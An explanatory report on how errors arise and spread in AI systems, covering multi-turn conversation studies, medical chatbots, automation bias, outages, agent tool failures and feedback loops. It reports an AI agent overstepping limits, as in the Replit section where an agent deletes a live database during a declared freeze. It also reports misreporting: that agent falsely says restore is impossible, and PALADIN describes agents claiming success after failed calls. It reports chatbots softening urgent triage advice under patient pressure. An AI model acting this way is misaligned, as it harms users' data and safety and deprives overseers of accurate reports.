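*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a user reveals a request gradually. In one example, a school math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The problem is easy when it arrives in a single message, because he gains 12 an hour and so needs five hours. In the gradual version, the user opens by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready, and may mention the melting only in the fifth message. A model that answered after the fourth message would have given three hours, and would then have to discard that answer.

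The researchers split 600 tasks in this way, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, and used another language model to simulate the user. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each format. On average, they performed 39 per cent worse when the request came in pieces than when it came all at once. When the same pieces arrived together as a list, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss.

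For each task, the researchers also compared a model's best runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its worst (the 10th). The best-run score fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could mostly still do the tasks, but not consistently. They tended to answer before they had enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on their earlier answers even when these were wrong. In two models, the researchers also tried setting the *temperature* to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the choice of words, but a gap of around 30 points remained.

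The effect has since shrunk but not disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the same team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33 per cent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller average loss of 11.7 per cent when ten models could look up documents to answer factual questions. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Google's Gemma 4 lost only 0.7 points, but its answers varied almost twice as much from run to run.

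Models' scores also fall over ordinary follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' question threads, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score dropped from 74.7 to 68.6 per cent. These drops are harder to interpret because follow-up questions may be more difficult than first questions, and the automatic grader in *ToolTurns* had no access to the evidence that a model had gathered in earlier turns.

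Users also change their minds, and because the old value stays in the conversation, the model has to work out which value still counts. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro reporting an outdated price after the user had revised it several times, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 627 cases and found that the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more withdrawn or replaced information. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also found substantial performance losses in both leading and open models.

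Chatbots can endanger users by wrongly revising their advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma with simulated patients. The chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but they tended to give less urgent advice once the patient insisted that the bleeding was slight or had nearly stopped. A patient who wants reassurance will probably rate such a reply as helpful, so satisfaction scores are unlikely to reveal the problem.

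### Use outside the domain

When staff apply a model for adults to a fifteen-year-old, the result can be wrong even if every field is complete and every value correct, because the model learned what is normal for adults. Checks on the format and range of the data will not catch this mistake unless the system also requires the patient's age and stops if the patient is too young. The model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for an age check, because uncertainty estimates seldom flagged unfamiliar groups of patients in tests by Ulmer and colleagues.

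The boundary is especially hard to draw for general-purpose chatbots because they will answer questions on almost anything. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked the use of AI chatbots in medicine as the most significant health technology hazard of 2026, citing examples such as confident wrong diagnoses and invented body parts. The ranking does not measure how often chatbots cause harm.

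### When people and chatbots decide together

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what members of the public achieve with a chatbot's help. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants received one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They had to name possible conditions and choose an action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

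| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing an action, but had 1.76 times their odds of correctly naming a condition.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, roughly 26 points below the original 95 per cent, because they did not receive the necessary facts or did not use them properly. Accuracy fell by more than 30 further points between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers.

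The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39 per cent were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

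The AI systems themselves caused some of these failures. Two participants described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Some replies also gave users in the UK an Australian emergency number or part of an American phone number.

The participants took part between August and October 2024, so it is uncertain how much of the gap remains with current models. Better models should give better advice, but users still have to recognise it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about equally, while five physicians saw clear differences. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier one. Doctors may benefit more from such tools. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which AI assistance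 improved diagnosis over conventional resources, although doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than people did. This difference is a reason for caution about results from simulated users, including those of Laban and colleagues, who expect larger losses with real people.

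### Automation bias

Many of those participants failed to use good advice, but people also make the opposite mistake of accepting bad advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes the bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to watch gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. The habit is hard to break because doing this is often sensible.

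*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers to medical questions with and without a language model's help. The model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But physicians resisted incorrect recommendations far less often when they saw a supporting citation (35 per cent) than when they saw none (92 per cent).

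The 57-point fall is very large, but it does not prove that citations cause false reliance, because the physicians themselves judged whether a cited source supported the answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to think the source supported it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate among experts who received wrong advice must have been higher. Correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in only 29 assessments. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

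### Whose error is it?

One objection to the term "user error" is that it blames the last person who touched the system, who often had no say in its design. The staff member in the Chinese laboratory, for instance, could release an impossible result only because the software allowed it. Likewise, if about half of users leave something important out of their first message, this is normal behaviour and the product has to handle it. A provider that blames its users for such failures also has less reason to fix the product. Medical-device standards use the term "use error" partly to avoid assigning blame.

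A provider does not decide how many patients a nurse looks after, whether staff get any training, or whether anybody follows the written procedures. The AI Act therefore gives deployers duties as well. Article 26 requires them to assign the oversight of high-risk systems to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires providers to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. If the bias comes mainly from limited attention, awareness won't help much unless the deployer also gives people time to check.

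Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends partly on how widespread the mistake is. A mistake that users make in every hospital is likely caused by the design, while one that is common in one hospital and rare elsewhere is more likely caused by that hospital's training and staffing. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home is not a deployer under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. That person has no employer to provide training or a second check, so the design has to prevent or catch more mistakes.

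### What helps at the interface

The easiest way to handle slips is usually to make them impossible. A form can fix the unit, offer a list instead of free text, refuse implausible values, and mark any value that the software filled in. To catch a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms, the software can compare it with the patient's own record. A weight of 154 kilograms is possible for an adult, but not for one who weighed 71 last month. Mandatory fields can backfire, because a user who does not know the answer may type anything to get past the form, and a wrong value is harder to notice than a blank. An "unknown" option avoids this.

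In a conversation, the system can ask the user for missing information. The evidence that this helps is suggestive at best. Some participants in the study by Bean and colleagues mentioned further symptoms when the chatbot asked. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compared several versions of a programming chatbot. With a "proactive" version, 47 per cent of conversations stuck to the user's stated intention throughout, against 38 per cent in the control group. If each group had only 45 conversations, which would fit these percentages, the difference is four conversations and could easily be chance.

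The evidence that restating the request helps is stronger. In tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 93.0 on complete requests and 59.1 on requests given in pieces. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised the lower score to 76.6. In real use, however, no one can be sure in advance which message will be the last, and repeating everything at every turn raised the score only to 65.3. Handa and Azad found that restating could close the gap completely for document-search systems that first extract names or keywords from the question, but only partly for others.

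Zhang and colleagues tested a system that keeps a list of the user's current requirements, which raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. If users can see the list, they may also spot an outdated price before the system acts on it. Without this feature, users can do something similar by hand. Laban's team recommends asking the model to summarise all the requests so far, then starting a new conversation with the summary.

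Explaining an AI system's output does not reliably prevent automation bias. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. This takes extra time on every case, even when the machine is right, so it probably suits a difficult diagnosis better than a ward alarm.

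Some systems also act on a user's instructions, for example by sending messages or placing orders. The usual safeguards are to let users undo actions that the system can reverse and to ask them to confirm those it cannot. A confirmation helps only if the user reads it, and people who see one at every trivial step learn to click through. Confirmations should therefore be rare and specific. In the laboratory, a box that read "Release result?" would probably not have stopped anyone, but one showing that the new value was 160 times the patient's previous one might have.

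Undo requires less foresight than confirmation, because users can respond after seeing what happened. For actions that would otherwise be final, a short delay before an email is sent or an order reaches the pharmacy gives users time to cancel. Neither undo nor a delay can reverse a dose that a nurse has already given. There is little controlled evidence on confirmation and undo in AI systems, so the case for them rests mainly on this kind of reasoning and on experience with ordinary software.

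## How do errors spread between an AI system and the systems connected to it?

A form can prompt a nurse to check an unusual weight before the system acts on it. But people usually don't check data arriving from other software, so one changed setting can affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Errors also spread from a model's output to the programs that read it, and sometimes back to the model.

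### When the source changes

On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions triggered an outage at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. The change affected the input to a machine-learning model, and most of the core traffic through Cloudflare's network stopped (Cloudflare, 2025). Its engineers first suspected an attack.

The model estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. A file lists the traits of a request that the model uses, called *features*, and a database query rebuilds this file every five minutes. At 11:05, engineers changed the database permissions so that users could see the details of tables they already had access to. The query had always looked up a table's columns without specifying the database, so it now also returned rows from a second database. This increased the number of features in the file from the usual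 60 or so to more than 200. The proxies, which pass on web traffic, had reserved memory for only 200.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy. The newer one crashed, and visitors got error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked many real people. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing, which made the fault hard to diagnose. Most traffic was back by 14:30.

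Almost every part met its own specification. The database returned accurate results, the query ran as written, and the limit of 200 was more than three times what the model needed. Only the crash looks like an ordinary defect, since the proxy could have kept using the previous file. The outage came from an assumption, not included in any specification for the database, that the query would return results from only one database.

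Such assumptions are common because an interface specification usually lists the fields and their types but gives much less detail about what the values mean. A change of format is the easiest to catch, because the import will probably fail at once if a number arrives as text. A change of unit passes a type check, though a range check may catch it. A change of meaning can pass both. For example, a hospital's "discharge time" might at first record when a doctor signed the form, and later when the patient left the bed. Both are valid times a few hours apart, so a model trained on the first will make slightly wrong predictions for every patient.

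Stale data can look normal. A sensor that loses its connection may send nothing, an error code or its last reading again. A repeated temperature of 37.0 degrees could mean a stable patient or a loose cable, and the receiving system can't distinguish these cases unless each reading carries the time of measurement. That timestamp can still be misleading if a server in between replaces it with the time it forwarded the reading.

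Missing data are hard to recognise when a service returns the same empty list whether it found nothing or the search failed. The receiving system may also carry on with less information. During Cloudflare's outage, the company's email filter temporarily lost a source of data on senders' addresses and kept processing mail, but detected spam less accurately. Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers, but such a loss looks much like normal operation from the outside.

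### When the supplier changes the model

Many products send each request to a language model run by a supplier, through an API, a fixed way for one program to call another. ISO/IEC's *Outline for Reliability of AI systems* (2024), an early committee document, gives a sample case in which developers let their system use the supplier's latest model automatically, because newer versions had done better in their field. After some updates, the model no longer produced output in the form the system required. The system failed, and the developers had to rewrite their instructions to the model.

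For example, a hospital program might require a reply that consists only of {"risk": "high"}. After an update, the model might add a friendly sentence before it or write "High risk" instead. A nurse would understand either version, but a program that requires the first character to be a brace would stop with an error or treat the risk as missing. Treating it as missing is more dangerous if the next program treats a missing risk as low.

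ISO/IEC classes the change as a matter of quality or adaptability in the language model, but as a reliability failure in the system that depends on it. This distinction is sensible, because the supplier may have improved the model by every measure it uses and never promised to leave out friendly sentences.

The outline excludes factual correctness from the assessment of reliability, as does its successor, ISO/IEC's proposal for a technical specification, *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024). Such an assessment could therefore miss an update that keeps the format of a system's answers intact but makes the answers worse. The outline is not quite consistent on this, since another of its sample cases counts a scheduling agent's incorrect meeting proposals as reliability failures.

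Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much changes when a customer moves from one OpenAI model to the next. They put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model name in each request. Because answers vary from run to run, they asked each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the difference was statistically significant and the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points.

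GPT-5.5 scored higher on average than GPT-5.4 in all three subjects tested (expert knowledge, difficult mathematics and following instructions), but it did reliably worse on between 5.0 and 8.3 per cent of the questions in each. A company whose product depends on one of those questions would get worse results from an update that the supplier measures as an improvement.

The next update, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, is closer to the ISO/IEC case. The score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under loose marking, which first removes superficial differences in format. Almost all of the loss therefore came from these differences, which people tend to overlook but which can make a connected program fail. The test uses public instruction-following prompts, so it does not measure how many real products the update broke.

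A customer can often *pin* a version, which means continuing to call a named older model. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), suppliers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so pinning mostly gives the customer time to test the replacement. This testing takes more work than it might seem, because one user's question may pass through separate model calls for a safety check, classification, rewriting, answering and formatting, and each call must be retested.

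Pinning does not cover everything the supplier controls. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites changes to a supplier's infrastructure that sent up to 16 per cent of requests to the wrong place and inserted stray characters into outputs, while the address customers called stayed the same.

Structured output modes, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends, are a stronger remedy for format errors. Where a supplier offers them, they can guarantee the format by restricting the model to text that fits a given pattern, but they do not guarantee that the content is correct. A model that has to choose between "high" and "low" will choose one even if the laboratory result was missing.

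### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

Errors matter more when a task has many steps. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools, such as a search engine or a database, reads what they return and chooses its next action. If a task takes twenty steps, each succeeds 99 per cent of the time and every one of them has to be right, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

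or about 82 per cent. A part that fails once in a hundred uses has become a system that fails almost once in five.

Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance that every step succeeds can be anywhere from 80 to 99 per cent. It is 99 per cent if all the failures have one shared cause, such as a network fault that breaks every step in the same 1 per cent of runs, and 80 per cent if no two steps fail in the same run. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case for a given failure rate. The failure rate is usually less reliable than the independence assumption, because developers tend to measure it on clean inputs.

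Checking each step changes the result a great deal. In the table below, a check after each step catches some share of the wrong results, and the agent retries those steps once. The retry also succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the check never rejects a correct result.

| Share of errors the check catches | Chance that all twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| Half | 90.4% |
| 90% | 97.8% |
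| All | 99.8% |

With one retry after each caught error, a step succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and *d* is the share of errors caught. At a catch rate of 90 per cent, allowing unlimited retries would raise the overall success rate only from 97.8 to 98.0 per cent, because unnoticed errors are not retried. Raising the catch rate to 95 per cent, still with a single retry, would raise it to 98.8 per cent.

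Retrying also helps only if the second attempt can have a different result. A service that timed out may well respond a second later, but a request that uses the old name of a renamed field will go wrong again. If half of the errors have lasting causes like this, the 97.8 per cent falls to 89.5. The check is still useful in these cases because it detects errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the agent can stop and ask for help.

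### What agents do when a tool fails

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks with faulty tools. They built working tools, then introduced a fault and made sure there was still at least one way to reach the right answer. The faults cover most of the error routes described so far: documentation that no longer matched the tool, agent requests that lost or garbled a value on the way, tools that timed out or crashed, results in an unfamiliar form, and sources that conflicted.

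The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3 per cent of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 45.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 41.0 per cent. On a sample of 200 tasks, the five models examined more closely scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher when the tools worked. The type of fault made a large difference. The twelve models averaged 58 per cent when the result only looked different, but about 26 per cent when the request had not arrived intact.

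After the first failed call, every model most often called the same tool again, in 44 to 76 per cent of cases. The researchers also gave models a second chance at tasks they had failed. Ten extra rounds raised scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 52.0 per cent with the extra rounds and 84.0 per cent with the hint. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which noticing errors helped more than retrying.

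In live use, however, nobody could give the hint, because it came from the people who had planted the fault. Both forms of help also began only after the researchers had marked the task as failed. The experiment shows how much a correct diagnosis would help, but it does not show how to get one.

The same data suggest that the twenty-step formula should not be applied too literally. GPT-5.4 solved 44.2 per cent of tasks with up to three tools. If each tool added an equal and independent risk, it would have solved at most 26 per cent of tasks with five or more, but it solved 42.2 per cent. Most other models' success rates fell further as the number of tools grew, though usually by less than the formula predicts. This is probably because the difficulty came mainly from the planted fault, regardless of how many sound tools surrounded it.

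Other experiments put the fault in different places. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) randomly rejected 10 per cent of tool calls, and performance fell noticeably at every level of difficulty. The drop is surprising because an agent that repeated each rejected call would need only about 11 per cent more calls. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) summarises a benchmark called Loud/Quiet, in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2 per cent of trials. It also summarises AgentChaos, which disturbed the connection between the agent and its language model, and success on the first attempt fell by up to 50 points.

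Explanations seem to matter less when the fault is obvious. *Same Error, Different Recovery* also cites work on agents that write database queries, where the database's raw error message helped about as much as feedback based on the database's structure. The error message already shows that something is wrong, and often where. The hints from Tian's team may have helped so much because many of the faults they studied gave no such signal.

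Realistic complications in tools also lowered agents' performance, by 12.0 per cent on average in *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026). Irrelevant information had the largest effect. Agents also found it harder to work around a missing feature than a system failure. One model tended to reply only that the service was currently unavailable, without looking for an alternative.

An agent that gives up is unhelpful, but the user at least learns that the task is not done. *PALADIN* (2025) describes agents that report success after a tool call has failed, which passes the error on to whoever reads the report. Its remedy is to train models on examples of recovery from failed calls, and its results suggest that models can learn to recover.

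### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent more than a hundred hours building an application with the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

The trouble apparently started when the agent's database queries came back empty. The agent then ran destructive commands. The application used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so the commands removed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

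The agent then made a second error by writing that the data could not be restored. Lemkin at first had reason to believe this, but he tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it was probably stating a guess as fact.

The agent's explanation that it "panicked" when it saw the empty results, which much of the coverage repeated, deserves little weight. A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer that may not be true, and neither account confirms this one from logs. The order of events is better established. The agent drew a wrong conclusion about the state of the database from an empty result, acted on it with permissions it did not need, and then gave a false report that nearly made the loss permanent.

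Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is the most convincing of these changes because it does not depend on the agent following instructions. SaaStr points out that the planning mode does not enforce a freeze once the agent is allowed to make changes.

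### When several agents work together

Some developers divide a task among several agents, for example one that plans, one that writes code and one that tests it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular frameworks for doing this on more than 200 tasks. Between 41 and 86.7 per cent of attempts failed, depending on the framework.

Six experts studied records of the runs and identified fourteen kinds of failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of this research, gives one breakdown of the failures. About 42 per cent came from how people had specified and designed the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37 per cent arose between the agents, when one withheld information or worked from a different assumption. The rest were failures to check the result properly or to stop at the right time. Adding a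 verification step improved success by 15.6 per cent but left most of the failures in place.

These percentages depend on how the experts sorted the cases. For example, a tester may approve bad code because its instructions were vague, and that failure fits two categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows several labels for one failure. The exact shares are less certain than the broad finding that a poor division of work or a lost message was enough to cause most of these failures, without any broken component.

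A false statement can also gain credibility as it passes from one agent to the next. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how one agent's factual mistake spreads. The other agents receive its message as input and build on it, and soon the mistake appears in several messages that seem to confirm one another. The paper calls this a false consensus if the share of agents that have adopted the statement stays above a set threshold for several rounds. A vote among the agents doesn't help at that point, because their opinions all come from one source.

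*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team. The study tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from three suppliers and keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately and then pooled their results. The factor was 4.4 in teams with a central agent that checked the others' work.

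The factor of 17.2 refers to errors in the record of a run. It cannot mean that teams failed 17 times as many tasks, since even a 6 per cent failure rate would then rise above 100 per cent. The effect on finished tasks was mixed. A centrally managed team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The statistical model behind these patterns is a rough guide, since it explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

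Simple arithmetic gives a similar result for central checking. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers agents that work on separate parts of a task, where any uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, a team of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. A team of twenty agents that each fail 1 per cent of the time fails 18.2 per cent of the time. If a central checker removes three quarters of the errors, this drops to 4.9 per cent. The resemblance to the factors that Kim's team measured is partly coincidence, because the two calculations count different things. A checker built on the same model as the agents may also miss the same errors they do, in which case it will remove fewer than three quarters of them.

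### When outputs return as inputs

A feedback loop can form even if nobody retrains the model. A program that summarises medical records might wrongly state that a patient is allergic to penicillin. A doctor copies the summary into a letter, and the letter goes into the record. A month later, the program reads the record again and finds two documents that mention the allergy.

The other way errors spread is through new training data. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes this in hiring tools that learn from past decisions. If a tool favours one group, the employer hires more people from that group, and they become the next examples of successful applicants. The employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

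The best-known mathematical account is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which analyzes software that sends police to areas where earlier records show crime. The same reasoning applies to a food inspector who visits one of two districts, North or South, each day. In this example, restaurants in both districts break the rules equally often, and each district starts with one recorded violation. The inspector chooses a district at random, with probability proportional to its recorded violations, and any violation found there adds one to that district's total.

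On the first day, the chances are equal. If the first new violation is found in North, the records become 2 to 1, so North gets two thirds of the visits and the second violation has a two-thirds chance of coming from there. If it does, the records become 3 to 1, and the chance that the third comes from North is three quarters. The probability that the first three violations all come from the same district is therefore 2/3 × 3/4, or one half, compared with one quarter if the inspector tossed a coin each day. After such a run, the records are 4 to 1, and one district gets 80 per cent of the visits although the two are identical.

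More data do not correct this. Ensign and colleagues model the process as an urn of coloured balls, in which drawing a colour can add another ball of the same colour. The split between colours eventually settles at a random value, and only the starting numbers affect how likely each value is. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely, so one district would end up with more than three quarters of the inspections in half of all cities with this scheme. If each starts with a hundred, the split would usually stay between 43 and 57 per cent. But if the old records were split 60 to 40, they would tend to stay that way, because 60 per cent of the visits produce about 60 per cent of the new violations, and the new data would seem to the inspectors to confirm the old.

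The problem is worse when the districts really do differ slightly. If visits find a violation 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the second should get about 52 per cent of the visits, but the model eventually sends it all of them. Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation with data from Oakland, California, for the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents. One area should have received 56.7 per cent of the police, but the model ended up sending it 100 per cent.

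Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can report a violation wherever the inspector is. By the paper's formula, giving these reports the same weight as the inspector's own findings would bring the 11 per cent district to 53.6 per cent of the visits, close to the correct share. For identical districts, the reports remove the drift completely. This assumes that residents report violations at the true rate, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime.

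The proposed correction discards some of the records. If North gets 90 per cent of the visits, the system ignores 90 per cent of the violations found in North and 10 per cent of those found in South. If the true rates are equal, the records kept from North are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and those from South to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so both counts grow at the same speed. Giving each record a weight that shrinks as visits become more frequent has the same effect without discarding any. Either method changes the data going into the software, so a city could use it without access to the supplier's code. In simulations, the corrected urn models appeared to settle at the true rates. After the correction, the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing program, also came to fluctuate around the right ratio, although they remained noisy.

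In the 90 to 10 example, the correction discards 82 per cent of all records, so the system learns slowly. It also requires a log of how likely each visit was, and it provides no information about a district that nobody visits. Most importantly, it repairs only the bias that comes from where the inspectors go. If they are stricter in North than in South, the recorded rates are wrong, and the corrected system will learn those wrong rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail under such conditions.

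An alternative is to choose a few visits at random and learn only from those. This is easy for restaurant inspections but much harder for a hospital's warning system, because the hospital would have to leave some flagged patients untreated to see whether the warnings were right. Hospitals can at least record which patients the model flagged and how staff responded, so that whoever retrains the model does not mistake a successful treatment for a false alarm.

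## Which design measures contain errors, and how well do they work?

Simple checks on format, range and timing reliably stop the errors they cover. Methods for detecting when a model can't handle an input work much less well, particularly on unfamiliar data, where people need them most. Backups often share a weakness with whatever they replace. Because every measure misses something, engineers usually combine several.

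### One request through a protected system

In another example, with invented thresholds, a hospital uses the same risk model for pregnant women and has added all the usual protections. A midwife opens a patient's record, and the program requests the latest urine protein result from the laboratory's server.

The server may be slow or down. A *timeout* limits the wait, for example to two seconds, after which the program tries again. These retries can slow an overloaded server further by sending it more requests. A *circuit breaker* counts failed calls and, after five in a row, blocks further calls for a while before letting one through as a test. If the program scores 300 patients one after another, with three attempts for each, it spends half an hour waiting when the server is down. A circuit breaker would open after about ten seconds. Neither measure checks whether an answer that arrives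 on time is correct.

*Input validation* compares a value with rules set in advance. It must be a recent number in the right unit and within a possible range. If the server returns 456.56 grams per litre, the program rejects the value because it is far outside that range. The range is hard to choose, because one that is too wide lets errors through, while one that is too narrow rejects real but extreme values from the sickest patients. Two limits work better than one. The program rejects anything beyond the outer limit and asks someone to confirm a value between the two. Data from an organisation's own systems also need validation. A check on the size of Cloudflare's feature file before its release could have prevented the outage of November 2025.

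Validation rules usually check one or two fields at a time. An *out-of-distribution detector* compares the whole record with the training data and scores how unusual it is, so it may flag a combination of individually ordinary values that never occurred together in training.

If the record passes, the model computes a risk score and estimates its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the system *abstains*, meaning it shows no score.

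A *runtime monitor* then checks the result against a few fixed rules and can overrule the model. In this hospital, it raises an alarm whenever the patient's upper blood pressure reading reaches 160, whatever the model's score. The monitor is simple enough for engineers to test every path through it, and it does not depend on training data. But it covers only the dangers its designers anticipated, and it uses the same blood pressure reading as the model, so both will be wrong if the cuff was loose. This monitor can only add alarms. If it could also cancel them, it might suppress a correct warning.

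When a check rejects the request, the system can *fall back* on a simpler method, such as a scoring chart that uses blood pressure and symptoms and needs no laboratory result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) mentions an older form of this idea, *recovery blocks*, which switch to an alternative implementation when a result fails an acceptance test. The screen has to show which method produced the score, or users may mistake a substitute score for a real one, as happened with Cloudflare's bot score of zero.

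If the rejections started after an update, staff can *roll back* to the previous version, provided they kept it and it can still read the current data. A rollback does not undo anything midwives have already done based on the bad scores, so the hospital also needs a record of which patients received those scores. Rolling back also doesn't help if the problem came from the laboratory changing its units.

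If no method remains, the system makes a *safe stop* by withdrawing the score and hands the case over to the midwife. She needs to know why the score is missing and needs time to assess the patient herself. A person who has seen the system be right for months is prone to automation bias and may also be out of practice.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

Detectors of unfamiliar images do well on the benchmarks that researchers use to develop them, but the results do not carry over to other data. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors on seventeen collections of images, including birds, line drawings and satellite pictures. All seven use a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches a written label. The researchers set each detector to accept 95 per cent of the familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar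 ones it accepted. Every detector accepted more than 80 per cent of the unfamiliar images on at least one collection, compared with the 95 per cent that random guessing would accept.

The ranking of the detectors also reversed between image collections, because some detectors use the strength of the best match and others use its margin over the rest. On photographs of 200 bird species, a detector that uses strength wrongly accepted only 2 per cent of unfamiliar images, while one that uses the margin accepted 23 per cent. On ImageNet, a large general collection, the margin is the better guide, so a provider that chose a detector by its ImageNet results would have chosen the worse one for birds.

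The team's remedy is to reject an image if any one of several measures is unusually low. For one detector, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 38.1 to 28.8 per cent on average.

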